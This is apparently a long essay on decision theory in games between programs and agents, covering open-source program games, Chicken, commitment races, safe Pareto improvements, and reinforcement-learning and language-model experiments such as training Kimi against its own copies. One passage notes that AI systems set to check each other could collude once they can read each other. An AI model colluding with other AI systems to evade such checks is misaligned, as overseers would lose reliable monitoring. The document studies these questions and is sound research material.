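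Critch is right that a program that applies CDT to its final output will lose its partner's cooperation, as Orthonormal's causal program does. But FairBot follows a rule that someone gave it, without calculating the effects of printing one answer or the other. That person chose the rule before the other program read it, and the choice *caused* the cooperation. When Critch says that FairBot outperforms the Nash equilibrium, he means the equilibrium of the original game. In the program game, a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium.

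The point about impossible outcomes isn't decisive either. A deterministic program can produce only one output from a given input, so every alternative is impossible in the same sense. Anyone who evaluates the alternatives has to imagine something impossible, and the dispute is about what to hold fixed. A causal theorist holds the other program's output fixed, while an FDT agent lets it vary with her own. As we saw, FDT's defenders concede that they have no general account of how to let it vary.

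As in Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice depends on timing. CDT recommends writing code that cooperates conditionally if nobody has read the code yet, but defecting if somebody has. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the related point that program games require the programmers to be rational but don't explain how the program itself should reason or learn. So the programs are a good argument against building an agent that applies CDT to each output, but CDT itself also advises the builder against it.

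### Partial transparency

In practice, players rarely see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose X can replace her program with one that looks the same to Y's program but makes any move she likes. Y's program can't reward her for cooperating, because it would respond the same way if she defected. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a replacement, the equilibria in which nobody randomises between programs lead to the same moves as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect.

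Suppose player Y can only test the other player's program on sample inputs. If the program can distinguish a test from the real game, it can cooperate in the test and defect in the game. An FDT agent playing against Y has no advantage here unless the players are linked in some other way, because Y's move depends on the test and not on what the agent's procedure will output in the game.

Between these extremes, more information seems to help players cooperate. In experiments with simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency raised both the level of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the level that emerged as more successful programs spread through a population. They don't see this as entirely good, because some methods of keeping AI systems safe rely on the systems checking each other, and cooperation there would mean collusion.

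### Language models that write the programs

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, and began by testing how well models read code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were disguised, and 84% of the time when nearly every name in the code was scrambled.

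The experimenters then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The players could study each other's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other as they played. The experimenters told some players only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

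All three types generally did best against the cooperative players, but exploited them only moderately. The programs read their opponents' code most at the first stage. After that, they relied more on their opponents' past behaviour, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple reciprocal strategies like tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if more successful ones multiplied. Pure payoff maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

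We can learn little about the one-shot dilemma from these results. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could cooperate by rewarding and punishing past moves. Causal reasoners can do the same in any long enough repeated game without a known last round. These games did have a known last round, but a program can still play tit for tat without reading its opponent's code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models, instead of formal proof, as approximate interpreters of other players' code. Suppose that in the one-shot game X's program cooperates if a language model predicts that Y's program will, and defects otherwise. Suppose also that the model is right with probability r whatever Y's program does. Y then expects 10 + 40r from cooperating and 30 + 40(1 − r) from defecting, so he should cooperate if r is above 75%. The threshold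 is the same for an evidential reasoner facing a near-copy, but here Y can be a causal reasoner, because his choice of program affects what the model reads. At 88%, he expects 45.2 from cooperating and 34.8 from defecting. But nobody wrote the 239 test strategies to fool a model, and a programmer who tried to might well bring its accuracy below 75%.

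## When both players try to influence each other's predictions

Submitting a program, like signing a contract, works because the other player reads it before he moves. But each player may want the other to read his choice and accommodate it. In Chicken, where two drivers are on a collision course, only one can have that advantage. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
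| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Y swerves, X gets 4 by driving straight and 3 by swerving too. If Y drives straight, X gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing. So there are two equilibria without randomising, and in each one driver goes straight and the other swerves. If Y drives straight with probability s, X expects 3 − 2s from swerving and 4 − 4s from driving straight. These are equal at s = 1/2, which gives a third equilibrium where both drivers choose at even odds, average 2 each and crash a quarter of the time. X's security level is 1, which she can guarantee by swerving.

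Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player aims for an equilibrium that slightly favours her, the result may not be an equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, two drivers who both do this crash.

The rival theories do well here when an agent plays against a copy of itself. If Y's choice matches X's with probability q, an evidential reasoner values swerving at 1 + 2q and driving straight at 4 − 4q, so she swerves when q is above one half. Two such copies both swerve and get 3 each, as do two copies of an FDT agent. Two causal reasoners in the mixed equilibrium average 2 each.

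### When it pays to know less

Suppose Y has locked his steering wheel and X can see this. Under CDT and EDT she swerves, so she gets 1 and he gets 4. Once the wheel is locked, seeing it saves her from a crash. But he locked it only because he expected her to look and give way. If he had known she was driving blindfolded, locking the wheel would not have made her swerve, and they might each have averaged 2 in the mixed equilibrium. A player who predicts well and best-responds can therefore do worse than one who can't predict at all.

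A related problem affects the rival theories. Gary Drescher proposed it in 2010 under the name "agent simulates predictor", and the user cousin_it posted it on Less Wrong in *Example decision theory problem*. X faces Newcomb's problem, but this time Y has little computing power and predicts her choice from a general understanding of how she reasons. X has enough computing power to simulate his whole deliberation and find out what he predicted.

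Suppose X is an updateless agent. She would normally take one box, because she treats the forecast as depending on her own decision. But now she has calculated the forecast, and it looks to her like a fixed mathematical fact, the same whichever act she considers. Taking both boxes therefore looks better by $1,000. Y can't run X's program, but he can follow this short argument, so he leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. A weaker reasoner who couldn't run Y would still have treated the forecast as depending on her decision, so she would have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

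The obvious remedy is for X to choose her policy before she does the calculation. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017), Abram Demski took this approach for agents whose estimates of mathematical facts improve the longer they think. Such an agent needs to choose after her estimates have stopped being chaotic but before she gains the harmful knowledge. Demski left open whether there is a principled way to pick that moment.

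### The commitment race

If one player gains by choosing early, so does the other. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, not how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone she expects to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat herself. Each agent therefore wants to fix her policy before she learns the other's.

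Kokotajlo explains that "first" doesn't refer to clock time here. An agent is early if she commits herself before learning what the other has committed to, so two agents can both be early, even if they act years apart. In Chicken, this means that both drivers throw out their steering wheels and get 0. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, has a version in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.)

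Suppose each driver can either lock her wheel at the start or wait to see whether the other has locked hers. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has locked. If neither has locked, they play the mixed equilibrium and average a payoff of 2.

| | Wait | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Lock** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with a payoff of 2 in place of the 3. X does better to lock her wheel if she thinks Y is less than two-thirds likely to lock his. In the mixed equilibrium, each locks two thirds of the time and averages 4/3, and they crash about 47% of the time. When neither could lock, they averaged 2 and crashed 25% of the time. A lone leader gains from being able to commit, but when both drivers can commit, both can end up worse off.

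Demski points out that a player facing a simple best-responder should choose her whole policy by considering how her opponent will respond to it, which is close to updateless reasoning. If both players do this, either could do better still by reasoning at a further level. Demski expects each added level to make it harder for the players to settle on an equilibrium.

Agents who only want to defend themselves can also end up fighting. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two agents have each resolved to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, X can use at most 50, and neither gets anything without an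 agreement. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player two thirds of their maximum, which is about 33 for X and 67 for Y. If X insists on the first and Y on the second, their demands add up to about 117 units.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. He responds to the objection that threats and damaging fights are rare among people by arguing that a program could bind itself much more easily than a person can, since it could change its own code.

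### Two updateless drivers

An updateless agent may seem to have no need to race to commit first. When she faces a problem, she can work out what a wiser version of her past self would have wanted to commit to and do that, ignoring anything she has since learned that would weaken her bargaining position.

Anthony DiGiovanni responds to this claim in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He accepts that such reasoning might prevent careless commitments, such as one an agent makes only because she hasn't thought of another fair way to divide things. This assumes that she can really reason this way and convince others that she does. But knowing the other player's demand weakens her position. Two updateless agents will both ignore each other's demands, which puts them back in simultaneous Chicken.

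The outcome depends on their priors. Suppose each starts out thinking the other is 40% likely to drive straight. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 2.2 and driving straight 2.4, so both drive straight and get 0, even if each can see that the other is driving straight. If both start at 60% instead, swerving has an expected payoff of 1.8 and driving straight 1.6, so both swerve and get 3. Updateless decision theory doesn't determine which prior an agent should start with, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that the two agents will have the same one.

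An updateless driver who always goes straight gets 4 against a causal reasoner who predicts this and 0 against another driver like herself. The calculation for locking the wheel applies here too, so fewer than two thirds of her opponents must be like her for her to do better than a driver who waits. Her advantage over CDT in this game comes from causal reasoners giving way to her.

Exact copies who know they are copies can still swerve together. DiGiovanni doubts that agents with different origins will be similar enough for this. Two agents may use the same decision theory but differ in how they model the problem, what evidence they notice and how they approximate the ideal calculation.

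### Fair demands and proportionate refusal

A common proposal is to demand a fair share and to refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose X and Y are dividing 100 units, neither gets anything if they disagree, and X considers an even split fair. If Y demands 60, X accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Y then averages slightly less than 50, so he would have done better to ask for 50. X averages about 33, whereas she would get nothing by always refusing.

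This deters Y if he learns her policy before he settles his own. DiGiovanni questions whether he will. X kept her policy independent of his so that he couldn't exploit her, and Y may have done the same for the same reason. If he did, the proposal works only if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair. DiGiovanni doubts that agents will reason about bargaining similarly enough for that, partly because each may have learned to bargain with different opponents.

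The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on DiGiovanni's agenda. One commenter expected smart agents who follow FDT or something like it to solve the problem easily, since nobody gains by threatening an agent with the right policy. DiGiovanni replied that this is true once the threatener knows the agent's policy, but that the threatener may have committed himself earlier, when he expected the agent to have a different policy.

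A commenter on the April 2025 Less Wrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) defends refusal even against an opponent who can no longer change course. On this view, X's refusal punishes her opponent's earlier decision to commit irrevocably, and if agents who do this keep being refused, fewer will do it. That is plausible if agents learn from what happens to others like them. But refusing doesn't help X against an opponent who committed without considering how she would respond.

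The post proposes a rule meant to limit the damage when both players have already demanded too much. The players first split the pie evenly. Each then destroys whatever the other holds beyond the share she meant to leave him, plus half a percentage point for every point by which she ends up short of her own demand. If both demanded 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both demanded 60%, each ends up with only 20%, so the rule keeps losses small only when the demands are nearly compatible. The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. Each player does better by making an exception for stubborn opponents who committed themselves without knowing about the exception, but this makes stubbornness advantageous again.

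Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler kind of refusal. Each player starts with the outcome she considers fair and, if the other won't accept it, moves down a list of outcomes that are a little worse for him and worse still for her. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should have an outcome in common. The players waste a little by settling on it, but neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that Y may refuse to use the procedure at all. If he agrees to it, X has less to fear from a disagreement and may ask for more, so a confident Y might prefer to keep the threat of a costly fight.

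### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the players' demands alone and reduces the harm when they conflict. One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how players bargain that produces a Pareto improvement however they would otherwise have played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea, and according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the territory with the same probability that it would have won the war.

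The word "safe" matters because players may disagree about what would have happened. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares a game of Chicken with a trivial game that pays both players $5, and points out that the better game depends on which equilibrium they would play in Chicken. In our version, a driver who expects the other to swerve will turn down an offer of 3 each, because she expects to get 4. If each driver expects the other to swerve, no fixed division will satisfy them both.

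Making crashes less harmful can leave drivers worse off. If padded bumpers raised the payoff for a crash from 0 to 0.5, drivers in the mixed equilibrium would go straight two thirds of the time instead of half, and their average payoff would fall from 2 to about 1.67. The improvement therefore has to preserve the players' incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for a new game in which each player's payoffs are m times the old ones plus b, where m is positive and both numbers can differ between players. Best responses don't change, so the equilibria stay the same. If no outcome is worse for anyone than before and at least one is better for someone, the players can accept the new game without agreeing on how they would have played the old one.

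In their method, the players choose tokens. In our game, the drivers would first bind themselves to swerve on the road whatever they write, then write "swerve" or "straight" on slips of paper. Swerving earns them 6 units in total. They also bind themselves to make payments that leave each driver with what the tokens would have earned as real moves. This uses up all 6 units if both wrote "swerve", leaves 1 over if only one wrote "straight", and leaves all 6 over if both wrote "straight". They can't keep the remainder without changing their incentives, so they sell the right to it in advance to an outsider and split the price. If the outsider expects the mixed equilibrium, that right is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 6 = 2. At this price each driver gains 1, which brings their average payoff to 3, the same as if both had always swerved.

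Payments between the drivers alone wouldn't work in this game. Mutual swerving already gives the highest total, so both drivers must still get 3 from it. Each driver can also get more or less than 3, and any m and b that keep 3 fixed and raise the payoffs on one side of it will lower those on the other. Payments helped more in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on two-player games with random payoffs, where they made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods had. But they also tended to make it harder for players to agree on an improvement, since payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

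To use the token method, the drivers need a way to make binding agreements, a currency that both value, and an outsider who can't influence how they play. They also have to believe that they would play the token game as they would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes a version of this for games with the same structure. The drivers don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won. Even if the method's requirements are met, a driver may refuse because she thinks she would do better by locking her own wheel first.

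When several safe improvements are available, the players must also choose the same one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partially solve this problem for players who submit programs. Each program has a default policy and a set of outcomes it will accept in place of a clash, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both programs follow their defaults.

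DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be made better for one player without being worse for another. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff for swerving while the other drives straight, so with this guarantee a clash would leave a driver no worse off than giving way. The players must be able to read each other's programs and must use the same rule for picking among the outcomes they both accept. Choosing that rule is a coordination problem without a conflict of interest, so a focal point could solve it. Each player must also be certain that the other won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. They don't need the same priors, or even accurate beliefs about each other.

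This guarantee can leave both drivers worse off if they take it into account when they choose their defaults. If each driver always gets 1 from a crash, driving straight yields 4 or 1 and swerving yields 3 or 1, so neither has a reason to swerve. If both drive straight, they get 1 each, half of what they averaged in the mixed equilibrium without the guarantee. DiGiovanni's agenda compares this risk to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. To prevent it, the agenda considers requiring that a player's demands not depend on whether the other player takes part in the scheme, or that they not depend on whether she *expects* him to. DiGiovanni hasn't settled which condition is necessary. Either would be hard to verify, because Y can read what X is demanding now, but he also needs to know what she would have demanded if he had stayed out.

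## How to judge whether one decision theory outperforms another

A driver who always goes straight in Chicken beats causal reasoners who give way, but crashes into drivers like herself. Her results depend on whom she meets as well as on how she reasons, so we have to decide what to compare before we can say that her theory outperforms CDT. Some writers compare acts, while others compare policies, programs or whole populations. They often don't say which, and the verdict on CDT depends on which they choose.

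### Four ways to keep score

A blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares distinguishes them. A blackmailer knows a secret that would cost her and X $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless X sends her $1,000 within a day. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, so she runs it only if she predicts that X will pay. Suppose she always recognises a payer, but mistakes a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000.

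Once the letter has arrived, paying costs X $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. But a policy of paying always brings a letter and always costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average. FDT and UDT recommend refusing, even after the letter has arrived, because that policy saves X $100 on average. If the blackmailer made her mistake more than once in a thousand times, paying would cost less on average, and FDT would recommend it.

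Suppose an engineer is building an agent that will meet this blackmailer. Whatever theory he follows himself, he wants a program that refuses to pay, because the blackmailer will base her prediction on the program he builds. But the program needn't follow FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a vengeful causal reasoner would do as well. Such an agent would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay, so it prefers the effects of refusing. The engineer can use any method that works, but changing an agent's preferences spoils a comparison between decision theories, as we saw when players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cared about each other.

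We can also ask which type of agent would multiply if richer agents had more successors. The answer depends on whether blackmailers can tell refusers from payers. If they can't, and they threaten everybody, refusers lose $1,000,000 each and payers lose $1,000 each.

| Standard | What it compares in the blackmail case | What does better |
|---|---|---|
| The better act in the situation | A loss of $1,000 from paying and $1,000,000 from refusing | Paying (CDT, EDT) |
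| The better policy to be known for | A loss of $1,000 for payers and an average of $900 for refusers | Refusing (FDT, UDT) |
| The better program to build | The losses of every program the engineer could write | Any program that refuses, including a vengeful causal reasoner |
| The type that spreads | The number of successors each type leaves in a given population | Refusers if blackmailers can recognise them well enough, otherwise payers |

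### If causal reasoners are rational, why aren't they rich?

The best-known argument against CDT uses the second standard. Suppose 100 people take one box in Newcomb's problem and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. Critics ask why the two-boxers end up with so much less money if their choice is the rational one.

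Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978, and David Lewis in 1981, that such problems put rational people at an unfair disadvantage. The one-boxers are richer only because the predictor offered them more. Of the 100 one-boxers, 99 chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while 99 of the 100 two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000. Two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box had the same contents, whether it was full or empty.

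FDT's advocates can't base their case on average wealth either, because the smoking problem produces the same averages. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer $1,000,000, and a lesion that makes people love smoking raises their chance of cancer from 1% to 99%. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers average $11,000 and abstainers $990,000. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares recommend smoking, so they have to explain why higher average payoffs support one-boxing but not abstaining.

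Their answer is that the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion doesn't. To show that this matters, they compare the contract that binds a causal reasoner to take one box with a second contract, which binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would sign the first at once and refuse the second, so she too must see a relevant difference between the problems. A causal theorist can agree and explain the difference causally, since signing the first contract affects the forecast but signing the second doesn't affect the lesion.

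### Which problems are fair?

Anyone can invent a problem in which a given theory loses. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, and a predictor who rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. The second example is no reason to adopt "alphabetical decision theory". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory wins everywhere, and claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test because the predictor rewards any agent who predictably takes one box, however she reasons.

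Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet state the test precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent is always punished, while a causal reasoner may not be. Intuitively, a fair comparison would have the causal reasoner face a copy of herself, but they have no general method for adapting a problem to each theory in this way.

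Schwarz objects that the test is circular. A causal theorist will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control when she chooses, so the problem isn't fair. An evidential theorist will read "depends" as a matter of correlation, and on that reading EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

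He adds a case in which following FDT seems to make people miserable. X is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her unhappy, though she would much rather exist unhappily than not exist. She also has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, her father would probably have had none and she wouldn't exist. So under FDT she should have children. A causal reasoner in her position would stay childless, because she already exists whatever she chooses, and she would be happier.

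A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if father and daughter are certain to choose alike, because every generation then needs an earlier one that chose to have children for the same reason. If they are only likely to choose alike, the commenter said, following FDT makes it less likely that X never exists. Schwarz answered that he had meant the uncertain version and saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. I think the two are counting different people. Among people who exist, the causal reasoners are happier, and FDT does better only if the count includes people who would never have been born.

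Another defender of FDT argued that someone holding a blackmail letter may be only a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer imagines when predicting her response, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz concedes that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish causal reasoners on average in a population. He would rather test theories by their results in a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and by that test selfish causal reasoners generally do better. He says he can't prove that his test is better. I doubt anyone could, because each test assumes one side's answer. A population average includes the effect of an agent's character on which problems she faces, as FDT does. Schwarz's test holds the problem fixed, as a causal reasoner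 does when she compares acts. The choice between the tests has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer has good reason to care about the average, while the person with the letter may reasonably ask how the average helps her now.

### A causal reasoner who rewrites herself

As we saw, a causal reasoner would rewrite her own decision procedure if she could. To see what she would change it to, suppose X, a causal reasoner, can rewrite hers on Saturday. One Newcomb predictor examined her on Friday and has already prepared his boxes. Another will examine her on Sunday. Both are right 99% of the time.

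X still reasons causally when she rewrites her decision procedure, so she chooses the new procedure with the best effects. It takes one box from Sunday's predictor, because he will probably see this and fill the box. It takes both boxes from Friday's predictor, which gets her an extra $1,000, because nothing she writes can change what he did. This is true even if he foresaw the rewriting, because his forecast still isn't an effect of it.

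When a causal reasoner rewrites itself, writers on the forums call the result "son-of-CDT". It behaves like an FDT agent towards anyone whose forecast the rewriting influenced and like a causal reasoner towards everyone else. A commenter under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argued that if causal reasoners keep turning themselves into something like FDT agents, then FDT is winning. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that son-of-CDT and an FDT agent still differ wherever the change came too late to influence anyone's forecast.

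His example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks X for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. A causal reasoner who hears of this before the prediction will bind herself to pay, since that is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If she first hears of it after the coin has landed tails, she and her rewritten self both keep the $100, while an updateless agent pays.

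DiGiovanni compares CDT with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Someone may get better consequences by following simple moral rules than by calculating each time, but she can still be a consequentialist, because she follows the rules for the sake of their consequences. Similarly, X can give up CDT as a day-to-day procedure while keeping it as her standard for choosing procedures. Showing that CDT is a poor procedure therefore doesn't yet show that it is a poor standard.

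### Evolution in a simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the matter by experiment. In the main simulation, 10,000 agents meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other 1. At first, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect and a third follow FDT. Topper treats the defectors as causal reasoners. Each agent receives a signal of the other's type, which is right 90% of the time, and the FDT agents calculate that they should cooperate only when it indicates another FDT agent. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Another 0.1% get a new type at random.

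In the first generation, the expected payoff per game is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and they did well again in six runs with random payoffs. The signal had to be right about 65% of the time for FDT agents to have an advantage. At 60% or below, cooperation was never worthwhile for them, and they spread no faster than the defectors. When defectors started with a large majority, FDT agents still took over eventually, but not if Topper removed the random changes of type.

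FDT agents spread in this model because they can recognise their own kind. An agent with no decision theory would also earn 6.8 if it gave off the same signal and cooperated on the same cue. The model also doesn't let agents fake their signals. Suppose we add an impostor that looks like an FDT agent but always defects. It would get 4 from a defector, 10 from a cooperator and an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from an FDT agent, so in the first generation it would average 7.8, more than any other type. Topper concludes that other types can't invade a population of FDT agents, but in such a population the impostor would earn 9.4 a game and the FDT agents 6.7.

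Topper also simulated a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and causal reasoners 1,100, so FDT spread very quickly. When prizes and accuracy were chosen at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. FDT's success here follows almost directly from the set-up, because the simulation reproduces agents according to the average payoff of their policies, and FDT chooses the policy with the highest average. DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint about a 2014 dissertation by Daniel Hintze, which defined success as expected payoff before any observation and found that updateless agents were the most successful. Topper's simulation also gives causal reasoners no chance to commit themselves in advance, which they would do if they could.

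### What learning programs learn

Selection can also take place within a single program, as training makes some of its choices more likely and others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate what each act earns, usually take the act with the highest estimate and sometimes try the others. In its version of Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box earns 10 if that box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both boxes earns 15 if the opaque box is full and 5 if it is empty. The predictor knows the probability c that the program will take one box, but not what it will do on a given round, and fills the opaque box with probability c.

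Taking one box then earns 10c on average, and taking both earns 10c + 5. Whatever c is, the program's records show that taking both earns 5 more, so the program takes both more often and c falls. Its average over all rounds, 5 + 5c, falls too. It ends up earning 5 a round, although it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program never stops trying every act and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that passes Jeffrey's test for stable decisions. This restriction does no harm in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the program's probabilities, because the only ratifiable policy is the even mix, which is also the best one. Some programs never settle, such as one that plays Death in Damascus by nearly always taking the act it currently rates highest, and so can't reach the even mix of cities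 that would pass the test.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor predicts. If he forecasts each act with 99% accuracy instead of responding to c, taking one box earns 9.9 on average and taking both earns 5.1. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, so a standard program should learn to take one box. They also cite earlier studies in which programs assigned values to whole policies instead of acts and usually settled on the policy that EDT favours. Whether training favours CDT or EDT therefore depends on the comparison the trainer sets up.

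### Training Kimi against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model, Kimi K2.6, was trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on Prisoner's Dilemmas against itself. In one of the 32 prompts, two stallholders at a fair decide whether to hold their prices or slash them, and the other stallholder is another instance of the same model reading the same text. If both hold, each scores 1. If both slash, each scores 0. If only one slashes, that one scores 2 and the other loses 1. Cooperating, which here means holding, therefore lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other's by two.

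The grading rewarded defection, as follows.

1. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to the same prompt. Suppose that eight cooperate and eight defect.
2. They graded each answer by what its move would earn, on average, against the other 15. A cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07. A defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2)/15 = 1.07.
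3. They subtracted the group's average, which is 0.5 here. The cooperators end up with −0.57 and the defectors with +0.57.
4. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely, so the next group would tend to contain more defectors.

The grading holds the other 15 moves fixed, as a causal reasoner would, so a defector always scores higher than a cooperator in the same group. The group's average grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, so grades fall towards 0 as cooperation disappears. But training subtracts this average from each grade, which removes the loss from the training signal. If the experimenters had graded each answer against an exact copy of itself, cooperators would have scored 1 and defectors 0.

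In a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory after 70 steps of training as it was before. It also answered yes 18 times out of 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, up from none before training. But it never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether Less Wrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. Mentioning the forum seemed to be enough to bring back its earlier answer.

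The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and made several choices so that they could produce the effect with few resources. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their products on games like these. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training, although there may be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of how strong the pressure would be there, and developers might easily override it by training for the attitudes they want. The result also isn't evidence that causal reasoners earn more, since copies get 0 each if they all defect and 1 each if they all cooperate.

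An overseer's reasoning can also affect how an agent behaves. Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents whose overseer rewards them according to the expected utility of their acts. The agent uses a decision theory to seek reward, and the overseer uses one to calculate expected utility. The situation determines which of the two describes the agent's behaviour.

### Asking models which theory they prefer

The Kimi experiment followed up on a question that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues raised in 2024, when they introduced the test set now known as DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about Newcomb-like problems. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model favours taking one box.

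One capability question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is whether Alice, who is about to face the transparent boxes, should wear a sleep mask. An attitude question is whether waking up late causes heart attacks in an imagined case where one gene causes both. The paper also uses the question set to measure how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time.

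After training, 24 of Kimi's answers to the attitude questions switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. The net change was 22 answers, or about 32% of those that had agreed only with EDT. In one question, Kimi read that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey of Less Wrong users, and had to say which theory it agreed with more. It chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards.

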